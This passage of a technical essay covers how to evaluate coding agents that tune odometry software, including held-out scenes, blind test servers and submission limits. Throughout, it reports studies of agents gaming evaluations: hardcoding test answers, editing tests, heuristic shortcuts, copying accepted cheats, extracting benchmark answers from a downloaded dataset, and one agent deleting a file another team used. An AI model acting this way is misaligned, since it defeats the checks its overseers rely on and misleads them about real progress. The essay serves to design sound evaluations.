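Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a reward hacking gap, but honest, incomplete work can also produce one. Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler under continuous human supervision, without using these tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points because it often accepted invalid programs.

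Adding more demanding visible tests reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

The paper's appendix reproduces an earlier version of the work, which is closer to metric tuning because its agents optimised a number. In tests on 43 pieces of graphics-processor code, 73.8% of the optimisations ran faster in isolation without speeding up the full training program that used them. Asking the model to review its search for signs of gaming reduced that share from 78.5% to about 60% in the two best settings, but didn't help in two others. On a second benchmark, triggering the review after every improvement raised the share of false gains from 44% to 65%, so the agent's review of its own work isn't a reliable check.

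Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built their test from 154 difficult programming problems. Agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers classified suspicious work into three types:

- Hardcoding gives special treatment to individual test cases, either in the code or by reading the test file.
- Modified testing changes the tests or the program that runs them.
- A heuristic solution follows a rule that works for many test cases but doesn't solve the general problem.

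On 145 clearly stated problems, Claude Code hardcoded answers in 2.1%, Codex in 0.7% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems. Three of these solutions passed every visible and held-out test because the tests didn't cover the cases where the shortcut would fail. Language models that read the code were better than the tests at finding suspicious solutions. GPT-5 missed none of the known cases on clear problems and raised one false alarm, though the data contained only 12 confirmed cases across both clear and ambiguous problems.

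The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

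The tracker's scenarios cover more than metric tuning. They include tampering with a scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one, Faisal writes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker's rates therefore don't predict how often an agent would store trajectories.

A search loop also gives an agent many more opportunities to hardcode answers. If each proposal independently had a 0.8% chance of containing a hardcoded answer, the chance of at least one in 200 proposals would be 80%. The loop would tend to keep such a proposal, because hardcoding the answer lowers the error score.

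An odometry agent reads its log before every proposal, so a cheat recorded there may lead to more cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A developer who finds and rejects a lookup table should therefore also remove its entry from the log and its code from the version history.

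A planted trap can reveal copying directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. An odometry developer could leave a false ground-truth file in the workspace, with an unlikely detour in the path. If the agent's output contained the detour, the developer would know that the agent had copied from the file.

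### Misbehaviour or a badly written task

In the first Quran study, Codex followed its instructions to lower the score. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that those instructions didn't forbid what it did. This wasn't cheating under the narrow definition in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which counts behaviour as cheating only if a model goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Codex had permission to edit its program, and no rule covered special cases.

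The clearest evidence for blaming the task comes from nine ambiguous problems that Gabor and colleagues analysed separately. The tests for these problems rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents hardcoded answers to 22 to 44% of them, compared with at most 2.1% of the clear problems. The sample is very small (44% is four problems), but some of the nine were almost impossible to pass honestly. An odometry task could have the same fault if it required an error below 1 cm when the ground truth was off by more than that.

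However, an agent can often tell what a developer wants from an incomplete instruction. Nobody needs a program that finds verses only in recordings whose verses are already known, and Claude Code avoided special cases under the same instructions. The C compiler is a clearer case of misbehaviour because a lookup table isn't the compiler that the task description asked for.

Chen and colleagues tested two prompts, and the results support both explanations. An explicit ban stopped nearly all exploitation, so clearer instructions can solve much of the problem. But unclear wording doesn't fully explain the behavior. The milder prompt reminded agents that the labels belonged to a held-out test, which makes their purpose fairly obvious, and agents still exploited them in nine of 12 runs.

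The developer can reject a program with six stored paths without deciding whether the agent is to blame. Blame matters more when the developer is deciding whether to trust the agent with other work. An agent that reports a 2.2 cm improvement and explains that it comes from a scale correction for one corridor gives the developer a useful clue about a fault in the software. But it misleads the developer if it presents the same 2.2 cm as a general improvement, whatever the instructions allowed.

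A better instruction would tell the odometry agent to reduce error in indoor places it hasn't seen, and to treat the six recordings as a sample of indoor places. It would forbid stored trajectories and rules that identify a recording, and require the agent to list every condition it adds. It would still allow conditions based on brightness or speed.

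## Held-out scenes

Even after instructing the agent not to store answers, the developer won't know how well the tuned system will work in other buildings. To find out, the developer can keep some recordings out of the search loop and score the agent's result on them.

*Adaptive Hyperparameter Tuning for Black-box LiDAR Odometry* (Koide, Yokozuka and colleagues, 2021) reports this check on three programs that estimate a vehicle's motion from laser scans. For each program, an automatic search, not an AI agent, used six recordings from the KITTI driving benchmark to choose one fixed group of settings. The researchers then compared those settings with the original ones on five other KITTI recordings. The table gives the error as a percentage of the distance travelled.

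| Program | Six tuning recordings | Five held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GICP | 1.46% → 1.34% | 1.33% → 1.54% |
| LeGO-LOAM | 2.44% → 1.77% | 1.52% → 1.56% |
| SuMa | 1.52% → 1.35% | 1.23% → 1.21% |

Tuning lowered the error of all three programs on the six recordings, but almost none of that gain carried over to the held-out recordings. SuMa had little room to improve because its developers had already optimised the original settings on all eleven recordings. Koide and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the small number of recordings and the huge errors that occur when a program loses track, which lead the search to favour settings that reduce error on the hardest recording. Most of LeGO-LOAM's gain came from one road with few distinctive features, where the error fell from 13.33% to 3.07%.

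The results also show why the developer should score the original version on the held-out scenes too. After tuning, LeGO-LOAM did slightly worse on the held-out recordings than it had with its original settings. Without that comparison, the tuning would seem to have carried over very well, because the error was 1.77% on the tuning recordings and 1.56% on the held-out ones, which were easier.

The evidence that tuning harmed GICP is weaker than it looks from the averages. The averages appear to give long recordings more weight, and one long recording got much worse, from 1.43% to 2.00%. Three of the five held-out recordings improved. With equal weighting, the average error would have fallen from 1.28% to 1.22%. The changes ranged from −0.60 to +0.57 percentage points, so five recordings are too few to show whether the tuning helped.

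### What to keep together

A held-out scene is useful only if it differs from the visible scenes in the ways that new places will. Splitting recordings randomly by frame doesn't achieve this. A camera that moves at 1 m/s and takes 30 images a second travels about 3 cm between frames, so almost every held-out frame would have a near-copy in the visible set. Cutting each recording into a visible half and a held-out half is only a little better, since both halves have the same lamps, floor and operator.

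The developer should instead assign whole groups of recordings to one side or the other:

- All recordings of one place belong together, even if months separate them.
- Routes that share a stretch of corridor or road count as one place for this purpose.
- Recordings from several sensors on the same trip belong together. One dataset in *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis for Aerial LiDAR-Inertial Odometries in low-altitude flights* comes from 16 flights with three laser scanners on board, which makes 48 recordings but only 16 flights.
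- Recordings from one day may share weather, light, calibration faults and a way of carrying the camera, so the held-out scenes should come from other days.

The developer may also need to hold out a sensor rig, depending on what they want to claim. If every robot will carry the same camera, the held-out scenes should use that camera. If customers will fit their own cameras, the developer needs at least one rig that the agent never tuned on.

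Published splits often keep the test recordings out of training, but not the places where they were made. *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (2022) tested on one flight from EuRoC, a set of drone recordings, and trained on all the others. Four of the training flights took place in the same machine hall as the test flight. *OverlapNet* (2021), which recognises places from laser scans, was tested more strictly. It was trained on eight KITTI recordings, validated on another and tested on a separate part of KITTI, as well as on a recording from Michigan made with a different version of the scanner.

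### How overlapping routes leak

Cars recording driving datasets pass the same junctions repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample. The dataset's creators had split it by time, so the same street can appear in both the training and evaluation sets, even though no single drive does.

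Lilja and colleagues redrew the split so that training, validation and test samples came from different areas of the same cities, in proportions of 70, 15 and 15%. They retrained programs that draw a map of the surrounding road from camera images. The best camera-based program scored 72.7 out of 100 on the original split and 26.2 on the new one. Another program, trained on the original split, drew road edges that were hidden from its cameras, so it must have memorized them during training.

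A leaky split can also make a change that barely helps look like a large improvement. When the researchers trained one of these programs on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. An agent using the original split would have kept the change.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found the same problem in planning. In the first version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained four planners on the original split and again on a geographic split, then compared the two versions of each planner on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version's training data might still have included other drives through the same places, which the geographic version's data excluded. The table gives the PDM Score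 out of 100.

| Planner | Original split | Geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Different training data could explain some of these losses, but location explains most of DiffusionDrive's. It lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Scoring each version on its own split's test set would have hidden much of the effect, because the two test sets differ in difficulty. Scored that way, DiffusionDrive lost 2.1 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

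Apart from Ego-MLP, all these programs are large neural networks that can memorise a street. Odometry software with a few dozen settings can't, so overlapping routes should improve its score less. But its settings can still suit the lighting and texture of a familiar corridor, and an agent that can edit the code could add a neural network or a stored map.

### Leaving out one scene at a time

A developer with only six scenes may not want to give any of them up. Leave-one-scene-out checking uses each scene in turn:

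1. Put one scene aside and run the whole search on the other five.
2. Score the resulting version, and the original one, on the scene left out.
3. Repeat until every scene has been left out once, starting each search with a fresh agent and an empty log.
4. Average the six differences.

In the earlier model of the corner threshold, with five bright scenes and a dim one, tuning on all six scenes gave a threshold of 21 and an apparent gain of 0.81 cm. If the developer leaves out the dim scene, the search settles on 24, and the error in the dim scene rises by 2.88 cm. If the developer instead leaves out any one of the bright scenes, the search settles on 20.4, and the error in that scene falls by 1.31 cm. The average gain over the six held-out scenes is 0.61 cm, and the developer also learns that settings tuned on bright scenes transfer badly to dark rooms.

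The procedure takes six full searches, and it evaluates the search method, not the particular version the developer will install. If the settings were all listed in advance, the developer could instead run one search on all six scenes and use its log to find which version would have won without scene 5. An agent's log can't be used this way, because the agent had already seen the error on scene 5 when it proposed the later versions.

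If several scenes come from one building, the developer should leave them all out together. Lilja and colleagues do this with groups of cities and recommend averaging over the groups, because one group can be unrepresentative. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the same mapping program scored 40.5, 48.8 and 47.2 depending on which cities they left out.

### Search, selection and a final score

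With more recordings, the developer can divide the work among three sets of scenes:

1. The agent runs its search loop on the search scenes, which are the visible set.
2. The developer takes a short list from the search, perhaps the three versions with the lowest error, and scores them on the selection scenes. The best one wins.
3. The developer scores the winner and the original version once on the final scenes, and reports that difference.

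Choosing from the short list using the selection scenes corrects for some of the luck in the search. Suppose two versions differ by 0.5 cm in true error, and the difference varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Twelve selection scenes would rank them correctly about 93% of the time. But the winner's score on those scenes is again the best of several, so it is probably partly luck. With three equally good versions, the winner's error would look about 0.2 cm too low, so the reported figure has to come from other scenes.

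The developer should check the error on each final scene as well as the mean. Srinivasan and Paragiri give each serious candidate one of five labels, including one for a candidate that repairs some regions while damaging others. A version that lowers the mean error but doubles the error in both stairwells should get that label.

### How many scenes a check needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, from scene to scene, of the difference between the new and original versions. Over $n$ independent scenes, the mean difference has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The usual two-sided 5% test confirms a gain if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so

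$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad n=\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For $\sigma=1.2$ cm, this gives:

| True gain | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | 181 |
| 0.5 cm | 46 |
| 1.0 cm | 12 |
| 1.4 cm | 6 |

With six held-out scenes, the developer can therefore confirm only a gain of at least about 1.4 cm, or 14% of the original 10 cm error. This is optimistic because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. If the developer has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same six scenes, the gain must be at least about 1.7 cm. Estimating $\sigma$ matters less for a gain of 0.5 cm, where it raises the number of scenes needed from 46 to about 48.

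With six scenes, a real gain of 0.5 cm would pass the test about 17% of the time. When it did pass, the measured gain would be at least 0.96 cm, almost twice the real one. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a change is useless, and if a change passes, its measured gain is probably too large.

Recording the same place again helps less than recording a new one. If the differences in two recordings of one place have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 68 recordings from 34 places to match 46 independent scenes. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce the requirement from 46 independent scenes to 37, assuming the earlier figure of 0.6 cm for run-to-run variation. When the recordings form uneven groups, the developer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the groups. Poh and colleagues resample whole drives 2,000 times because errors in scenes from the same drive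 tend to be correlated.

More scenes also improve the search. In the earlier example with 200 candidates, some of them useful, the winner's real gain was 0.43 cm with six search scenes and 0.73 cm with 60. With 20 it would be 0.61 cm. A developer with 78 scenes might reasonably use 20 for the search, 12 for selection and 46 for the final score. Six scenes are too few to divide well, so a developer with only six would do better to leave one out at a time and record more scenes.

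### How a held-out set gets used up

Suppose the developer tests each version the agent returns on the final scenes and asks for another until one passes. The final scenes then become selection scenes, even though the agent never sees them. If no version has any real advantage, each has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 22%.

Held-out scenes lose their value as a test faster when the developer gives the agent more specific feedback about them. If the developer notices poor results on the two held-out stairwells and asks the agent to work on dark places, the next version will be tailored to those stairwells and may not do better on others. The same happens if the developer responds to the results by changing the agent's instructions, time limit or language model, even without telling the agent why. The bound for short descriptions applies here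 too, since each decision passes some information from the held-out scenes into the search.

Fixing the stairwells after a bad result is sensible, but the next unbiased score has to come from scenes that had no part in that decision. The old final scenes can move into the search set to make the next search more reliable. If new recordings are expensive, the developer can split the final scenes into batches in advance and open one batch per release, although a batch of 12 can confirm only gains of about 1 cm or more.

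It helps to keep a simple log of each time someone scores a version on held-out scenes and what they do next. A result from the first entry is much stronger evidence of improvement than the same result from the fifteenth.

### Meta's AIRA₂ experiment

The most detailed evidence on withholding data from an agent comes from agents that write and train machine-learning models for Kaggle competitions. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that the scores these agents reported for themselves kept improving during a 24-hour search, while their results on test data levelled off. When the researchers chose each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that earned a Kaggle medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

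Those points are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. No real developer can select by test score, and the researchers used the same test data to choose submissions and to judge them, so part of the gain was luck on that data. Still, the gain suggests that the searches had often found a better model than the one submitted.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a new agent, AIRA₂, partly to close this gap. Up to eight copies of a language-model agent work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor, and a central program chooses which earlier solutions they should modify or combine. The researchers divided each competition's labelled data at random:

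- The agents trained their models on 80% and could see its labels.
- The central program used 10% to score every solution during the search. The scoring ran in a separate container, and the agents saw the score but never the labels.
- The researchers used the last 10% only to choose the final solution after the search had ended.

Every solution and every repeat of the experiment used the same random split. The final result came from Kaggle's test data, so the setup matches the three-way split for scenes. A random split suits competitions with many separate examples, but it would be a mistake for frames from a few recordings.

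The tests covered 30 competitions with three runs each, for up to 72 hours. The main measure was the agent's percentile rank among the human entrants, where 100 is best. In the comparison run, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. Both versions in the table used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
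| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text puts the protocol's benefit at 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but its results table gives 15.0 and 19.7. The benefit was large by either count, and the discrepancy is smaller than the standard error of each difference, which is about 5.5 points if the runs are independent. At 24 hours, removing the protocol lowered the score as much as cutting the graphics processors from eight to one. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system reached 81.5 at 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best competing agent.

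### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the decline in earlier studies, and that the agents had not memorised their data. Their main evidence is that AIRA₂ kept improving for 72 hours even when the final solution was chosen by its search score. If the search had been overfitting the search data, solutions chosen this way should have become worse over time. Choosing by the score on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference.

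This is good evidence that AIRA₂ did not overfit much, but weaker evidence about the earlier agents. AIRA₂'s agents couldn't see the search labels, so they couldn't memorise them, whereas agents that choose their own validation data can see its labels.

The comparison run can't settle the question either, because it changed several things at once. Without the protocol, the validation data could differ between solutions, agents could make mistakes in their own scoring code or game it, and the same scores guided both the search and the final choice. Any of these could have caused the lost points. A better experiment would change them separately, for example by using the same validation data for every solution but letting the agents see its labels.

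The timing also doesn't fit a slow decline very well. Runs with the protocol were already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, and the gap grew by only about three more points over the next 69 hours. Without the protocol, the search stopped making progress but hardly got worse. Between 24 and 72 hours, its average rank fell by just 0.5 points, and the share of runs with a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

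The noise explanation does fit the arithmetic of choosing among noisy scores. Noise that shifts every candidate's score equally doesn't change which one wins, and candidates tested on a fixed evaluation set share much of their noise. In the six-scene example, the original version's errors range from 6 to 18 cm. If the agent drew six new scenes of this kind for each version, the mean error would have a standard deviation of 1.8 cm just because some scenes are harder. On fixed scenes, the difference between two equally good versions has a standard deviation of only 0.49 cm.

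"Noise, not overfitting" therefore overstates the distinction. Keeping a solution because of a lucky validation split also fits the search to its data, even if no model memorised any labels. A fixed set removes only the noise that candidates share, so a change can still score well because it happens to suit the six chosen scenes.

Such accidents are much more likely with six scenes than with a tenth of a Kaggle training set, which is usually hundreds or thousands of examples. AIRA₂'s steady improvement is therefore a reason to fix the search set and score it outside the agent's reach, but not to expect that scores from a search on a handful of scenes will keep reflecting real improvement for 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

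Hidden labels also have to be unavailable elsewhere. The researchers ran the agent AIRA₂ on 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code and found problems in five of the 11. In one, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. An odometry agent with internet access could do the same with any benchmark that publishes its ground truth, so the held-out scenes should be recordings that nobody has released.

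### Faults that new scenes don't reveal

Held-out scenes can't reveal a fault in the scoring, because the same scorer processes them. The late timestamps in the drone experiment were one such fault. AIRA₂ describes another, from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's scoring code stored the correct outcomes as words but set the error function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function returned an error of exactly zero for any prediction. Moving the scoring outside the agent's control protects against such mistakes by the agent, but not by the developer. If the official scorer had the same bug, it would report zero error on any number of held-out examples.

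Held-out scenes also can't show that the score measures the right thing. The planners without cameras had a low displacement error even on new nuScenes recordings. A planner that loses few points in new places may still drive badly. Ego-MLP lost the fewest points of the four planners in the geographic comparison, but its version trained on the geographic split scored zero in 30% of the scenes.

No split can test a condition that none of the recordings contain. If every scene is an office in daylight, dividing the scenes by place, day and rig can't show how the software performs in a dark stairwell. Rare conditions can also be missing by chance. If the software loses track in one place out of 50, a set of 46 scenes has a 40% chance of including no such place. Even after 46 scenes without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

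The developer can deliberately record the missing conditions, such as stairwells, glass walls, crowds and rooms with the lights off. These scenes should have their own results, separate from the average over ordinary places, because their share of the recordings doesn't reflect how often the robot will meet them. A few hard scenes may be enough to expose a severe weakness but not to estimate the error precisely, as with the two recordings without recitation in the second Quran study.

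## Blind test sets

A developer who keeps scenes back still decides how often to score them and what to change afterwards. In a blind evaluation, another party holds the ground truth and limits the number of attempts. It usually works like this:

1. The organiser records the test scenes and measures their ground truth. It publishes the recordings but keeps the ground truth private, apart from a few scenes that entrants can use to check their set-up.
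2. Entrants run their software on the test scenes and upload one estimated trajectory per scene. In some competitions they upload the software instead, and the organiser runs it.
3. The organiser's server matches timestamps, aligns the paths and computes the errors by the same rules for everyone.
4. The server returns a limited result, such as the mean error over all scenes. It may then refuse further submissions for days or weeks.

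In a blind evaluation, an agent can't copy the ground truth or edit the scorer, because someone else holds both. But blind evaluation doesn't correct faults in the measurement. Entrants supply the timestamps along with their trajectories, so an evaluation server could have shown the same false gain as in the PRAXIST drone experiment.

Some organisers also let entrants influence the scoring, as the Munich submission form does. *Hilti SLAM Challenge 2023* (Nair, Kindle and colleagues, 2024) let entrants submit their own sensor calibration. This avoids penalising them for the organiser's calibration errors, but it gives an agent more numbers to tune.

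### Uploading trajectories or code

A trajectory file contains only the result, not how the entrant produced it. The entrant could have watched the video and marked the loop closures by hand, chosen different settings for each scene, or run the software 50 times and submitted the smoothest path. KITTI's *Visual Odometry / SLAM Evaluation 2012* forbids manual loop-closure tagging and requires the same parameters for all sequences, but the server can't check either rule from the files. An entrant could tune for each scene without ground truth by choosing the settings whose output changes least when noise is added to the images.

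Entrants who upload trajectories can also use the whole recording before estimating any position. *MVP-SLAM* (Bikandi-Noya, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected a construction-site contest in which one task was to locate a hand-held camera within a building's floor plan. The organisers scored only accuracy, so the software didn't have to work in real time. The winning team fitted its finished trajectory to the floor plan and had a mean error of 24 cm. MVP-SLAM corrected its position during the walk and came second with 29 cm. Both approaches were within the rules. An agent told only to lower the contest error might well choose the offline method, even though a robot needs to know its position during the trip.

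Uploading code prevents most of this. In *Push the Limits of Localization*, a competition from the ECMR 2025 Workshop on SLAM in Challenging Environments, entrants submit a complete SLAM system in a Docker container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run. The organisers run it on private servers with unpublished recordings, so entrants can't correct those recordings by hand or choose settings for each one. The organiser can also supply the images one at a time so that the program can't look ahead. A program may still switch settings between dim and bright rooms, but it has to recognise the room by itself, as it would on a robot.

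### SLAM test servers

KITTI provides 22 driving sequences, 11 with public ground truth and 11 without. The server measures errors over all stretches of 100 to 800 m, in steps of 100 m. It returns an average translation error in percent and an average rotation error in degrees per metre, with plots that break these down by distance and speed.

In June 2012, KITTI required 72 hours between submissions. Since July 2016 it has allowed three a month for each benchmark. In a much stricter written policy, the organizers ask entrants to choose all settings on the training data and upload only the final result of each paper, once. The server would still accept 36 submissions a year for each benchmark, so compliance depends largely on entrants' honesty.

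The Technical University of Munich's *RGB-D SLAM Dataset and Benchmark*, an indoor dataset by Sturm and colleagues, contains 39 sequences, according to Fontan and colleagues. Its website scores a private test part. ETH3D SLAM has 35 test datasets and a larger training set, so an agent can tune on more varied scenes before it needs a blind score.

MVP-SLAM entered *The Hilti x Trimble SLAM Challenge 2026*, which Hilti and Trimble organised with the University of Oxford. *Hilti-Trimble-Oxford Dataset* (Centanni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge's 30 recordings, made over eight months of construction. Five have public ground truth and don't count towards the score, which leaves 25 hidden sequences. Entrants could see detailed accuracy plots for some of these, while the others affected only the total score. The challenge page lists no limit on submissions, but the organisers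 published the leaderboard only after the deadline and made solutions with manual corrections ineligible for prizes.

Bikandi-Noya and colleagues report that a trajectory also had to cover at least 99% of the reference positions to receive a score. An agent therefore couldn't lower its error by leaving out a long blurred stretch. In 2022, Hilti used a more lenient rule that awarded each position between 0 and 10 points according to its error. Incomplete trajectories could still earn points, but leaving out an inaccurate position didn't raise the score.

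Submission limits matter most when an agent uses the server inside its search loop. Princeton365's *Submission Instructions* allow three submissions every seven days from each email account. At that rate, testing 200 versions would take about 15 months. On KITTI it would take more than five years. The *Submission Policy* of ScanNet++, a benchmark of indoor scenes, allows only four submissions per task. With limits like these, the agent has to do nearly all its search on public scenes.

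The form of the feedback also affects how much an entrant can learn. The method described earlier needed 31 tests to work out the average error of ten stretches of a path. If a server reports a separate ATE for each scene, an entrant can alter every trajectory in each submission and so apply the method to all scenes at once. At three submissions a week, this would take 11 weeks. If the server reports only the mean over 25 scenes, the entrant has to work on one scene at a time, which takes about 25 times as many submissions. The mean is also less sensitive, since a 1 cm change in one scene's error changes the mean by only 0.4 mm.

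### Hidden tests for coding agents

Two 2026 benchmarks apply blind testing to coding agents that do robotics work, although neither includes odometry. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 51 simulated tasks, from controlling a robot arm to designing a mobile base. The agent develops a program with public tools and submits it to a separate verifier, which runs it with random seeds, scenes or physical conditions that the agent has not seen. The agents had no web search by default.

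In the task closest to odometry, agents estimate the position and angle of a block on a table from fixed-camera images while a robot pushes it. The robot's arm sometimes hides the block. Agents can generate practice images with noisy position labels and request up to six evaluations on a design set. The hidden test has 100 separate images in ten groups, followed by ten pushes of up to 60 frames each.

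The scorer averages only the five largest position errors in each group, $\bar e_{xy}$, and the five largest angle errors, $\bar e_\theta$. With distances in metres and angles in radians, the group's score is

$$g=\frac12 e^{-(\bar e_{xy}/0.01)^2}+\frac12 e^{-(\bar e_\theta/0.1)^2}$$

If the program misidentifies the block's shape, the group scores zero. Programs that process fewer than ten frames per second also lose up to 0.2 from their final score.

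Suppose a program is off by 2 mm in 55 frames of a push and by 2 cm in the five frames where the arm hides the block. Its mean error is 3.5 mm, which would score 0.44 out of 0.5 for position. Scoring the average of the five largest errors instead, which is 2 cm, would give 0.01. An agent then can't make up for failures during occlusion by improving the easy frames. But a few frames decide the result, so a fault in the ground truth or one unlucky moment matters more. The score also barely distinguishes an error of 3 cm from one of 30 cm, because both score almost nothing.

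Eight of the 11 agents averaged less than 16 out of 100 on the four versions of this task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 71.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, vary what the agent can see and do. Their benchmark has 1,156 simulated robot tasks, each with up to three settings:

- In Privileged, the agent can read the simulator's full state and reset the task without limit. It then submits a robot trajectory or controller, which a verifier runs in a separate container.
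- In Standard, the simulator runs outside the agent's container. The agent receives only sensor data and usually can't reset the task, but the simulation pauses while it thinks.
- In Realtime, the simulation keeps running while the agent thinks.

The researchers also removed expert solutions and demonstration data from the tasks they adapted, so that agents couldn't copy them. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks in the Privileged setting and 30% of the same tasks in the Standard setting. Both settings start from the same scene, so the difference measures how much the extra access helped, not how well the agent generalises. Unlimited resets helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact information about the objects did. On 54 tasks that also had a Realtime version, it solved 23 in Standard and 17 in Realtime.

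Verifying a Privileged solution in a separate container prevents tampering but doesn't show that the solution works anywhere else. The agent may have found a sequence of movements that succeeds only from that exact starting position. An odometry test would have the same weakness if the organiser hid the scorer but tested the program on the six scenes the agent can see.

### Visible and hidden scores

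Ma and colleagues directly compare development scores with hidden scores in one group of tasks, in which agents write a program that trains a controller for a robot arm. The agents could test their controllers during development. For the official result, the verifier reran the training program and tested the new controller, without using any trained network the agent had saved.

On the two tracks where agents could practise the kind of task in the final test, official scores were within 5 points of development scores. On the two robustness tracks, where the tests included disturbances the agents had never seen, official scores were 19 and 41 points lower than development scores. Several agents invented disturbances to practise on, but none eliminated the difference.

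The large drops therefore don't show that the agents had overfitted the development tests. The final test was different, so an untuned controller might also have scored much lower on it. The researchers would have to run an early version of each controller on both tests to separate the two causes.

KITTI allows a rough comparison of public and hidden scores for ordinary odometry. With its original settings, SuMa had errors of 1.52% and 1.23% on the two groups of public sequences that Koide and colleagues used, and KITTI lists its error on the hidden sequences as 1.39%. These results show no sign of serious overfitting, though the hidden sequences could be easier and the two tests may have used different versions of SuMa.

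Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution*, a retrospective on the Open Robotics forum, describes an apparently much larger drop. Over six weeks, two developers used coding agents, partly in an autoresearch loop, to write a controller that plugs fibre-optic connectors into a board. Their best internal score was 151.71. Their final public score was 112.75, about 26% lower, which put them 65th of 160.

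These figures compare the best of many internal scores with the public score of what may have been a different version, so they don't measure a gap between visible and hidden tests. The developers call the internal score a "peak observation" because results varied from run to run and the controller was still changing. Choosing the best of many noisy runs could explain much of the difference between the two scores. A proper comparison would average many runs of the submitted version on the internal test. The retrospective does report that local improvements often disappeared when the whole system ran again, which fits the earlier account of lucky changes.

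### Repeated submissions and extra accounts

An entrant can still lower a blind score by luck. Suppose an entrant submits useless changes to a server with 11 hidden scenes, three times a month for a year, and reports the best result. With the earlier standard deviation of 1.2 cm per scene, the best of the 36 submissions would look about 0.77 cm better than the original. With ten accounts, the best of 360 would look about 1.1 cm better. Combining the changes that scored well could lower the score further.

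KITTI forbids multiple accounts, asks for institutional email addresses and threatens to exclude the domains of people who break this rule. These rules make cheating harder, but they also make it harder for hobbyists to enter, and one person's violation could get a whole university excluded. In a 2026 medical competition, Grand Challenge requires verified profiles with real names and lets each person join only one team, but several people from one laboratory could still form separate teams.

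KITTI also rejects small modifications of existing methods and tells their developers to use a split of the training data instead. This rule reduces the number of submissions, but it would probably exclude systems like the one in this example, where an agent has tuned existing odometry software.

An organiser can instead return less information, for example by using the Ladder to report only clear improvements. This makes it harder for honest entrants to find their mistakes. If the only feedback is a poor total score, a wrong coordinate frame can look like bad odometry. A few scenes with public ground truth, like the five in the Hilti–Trimble challenge, let entrants find such mistakes without using the hidden scenes.

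### Reconstructing the ground truth

An agent that has the test recordings can reconstruct the paths offline from the images, as it could for the visible scenes, and upload them as if its odometry software had produced them. Fontan and colleagues note that researchers commonly use such reconstructions when they have no ground truth.

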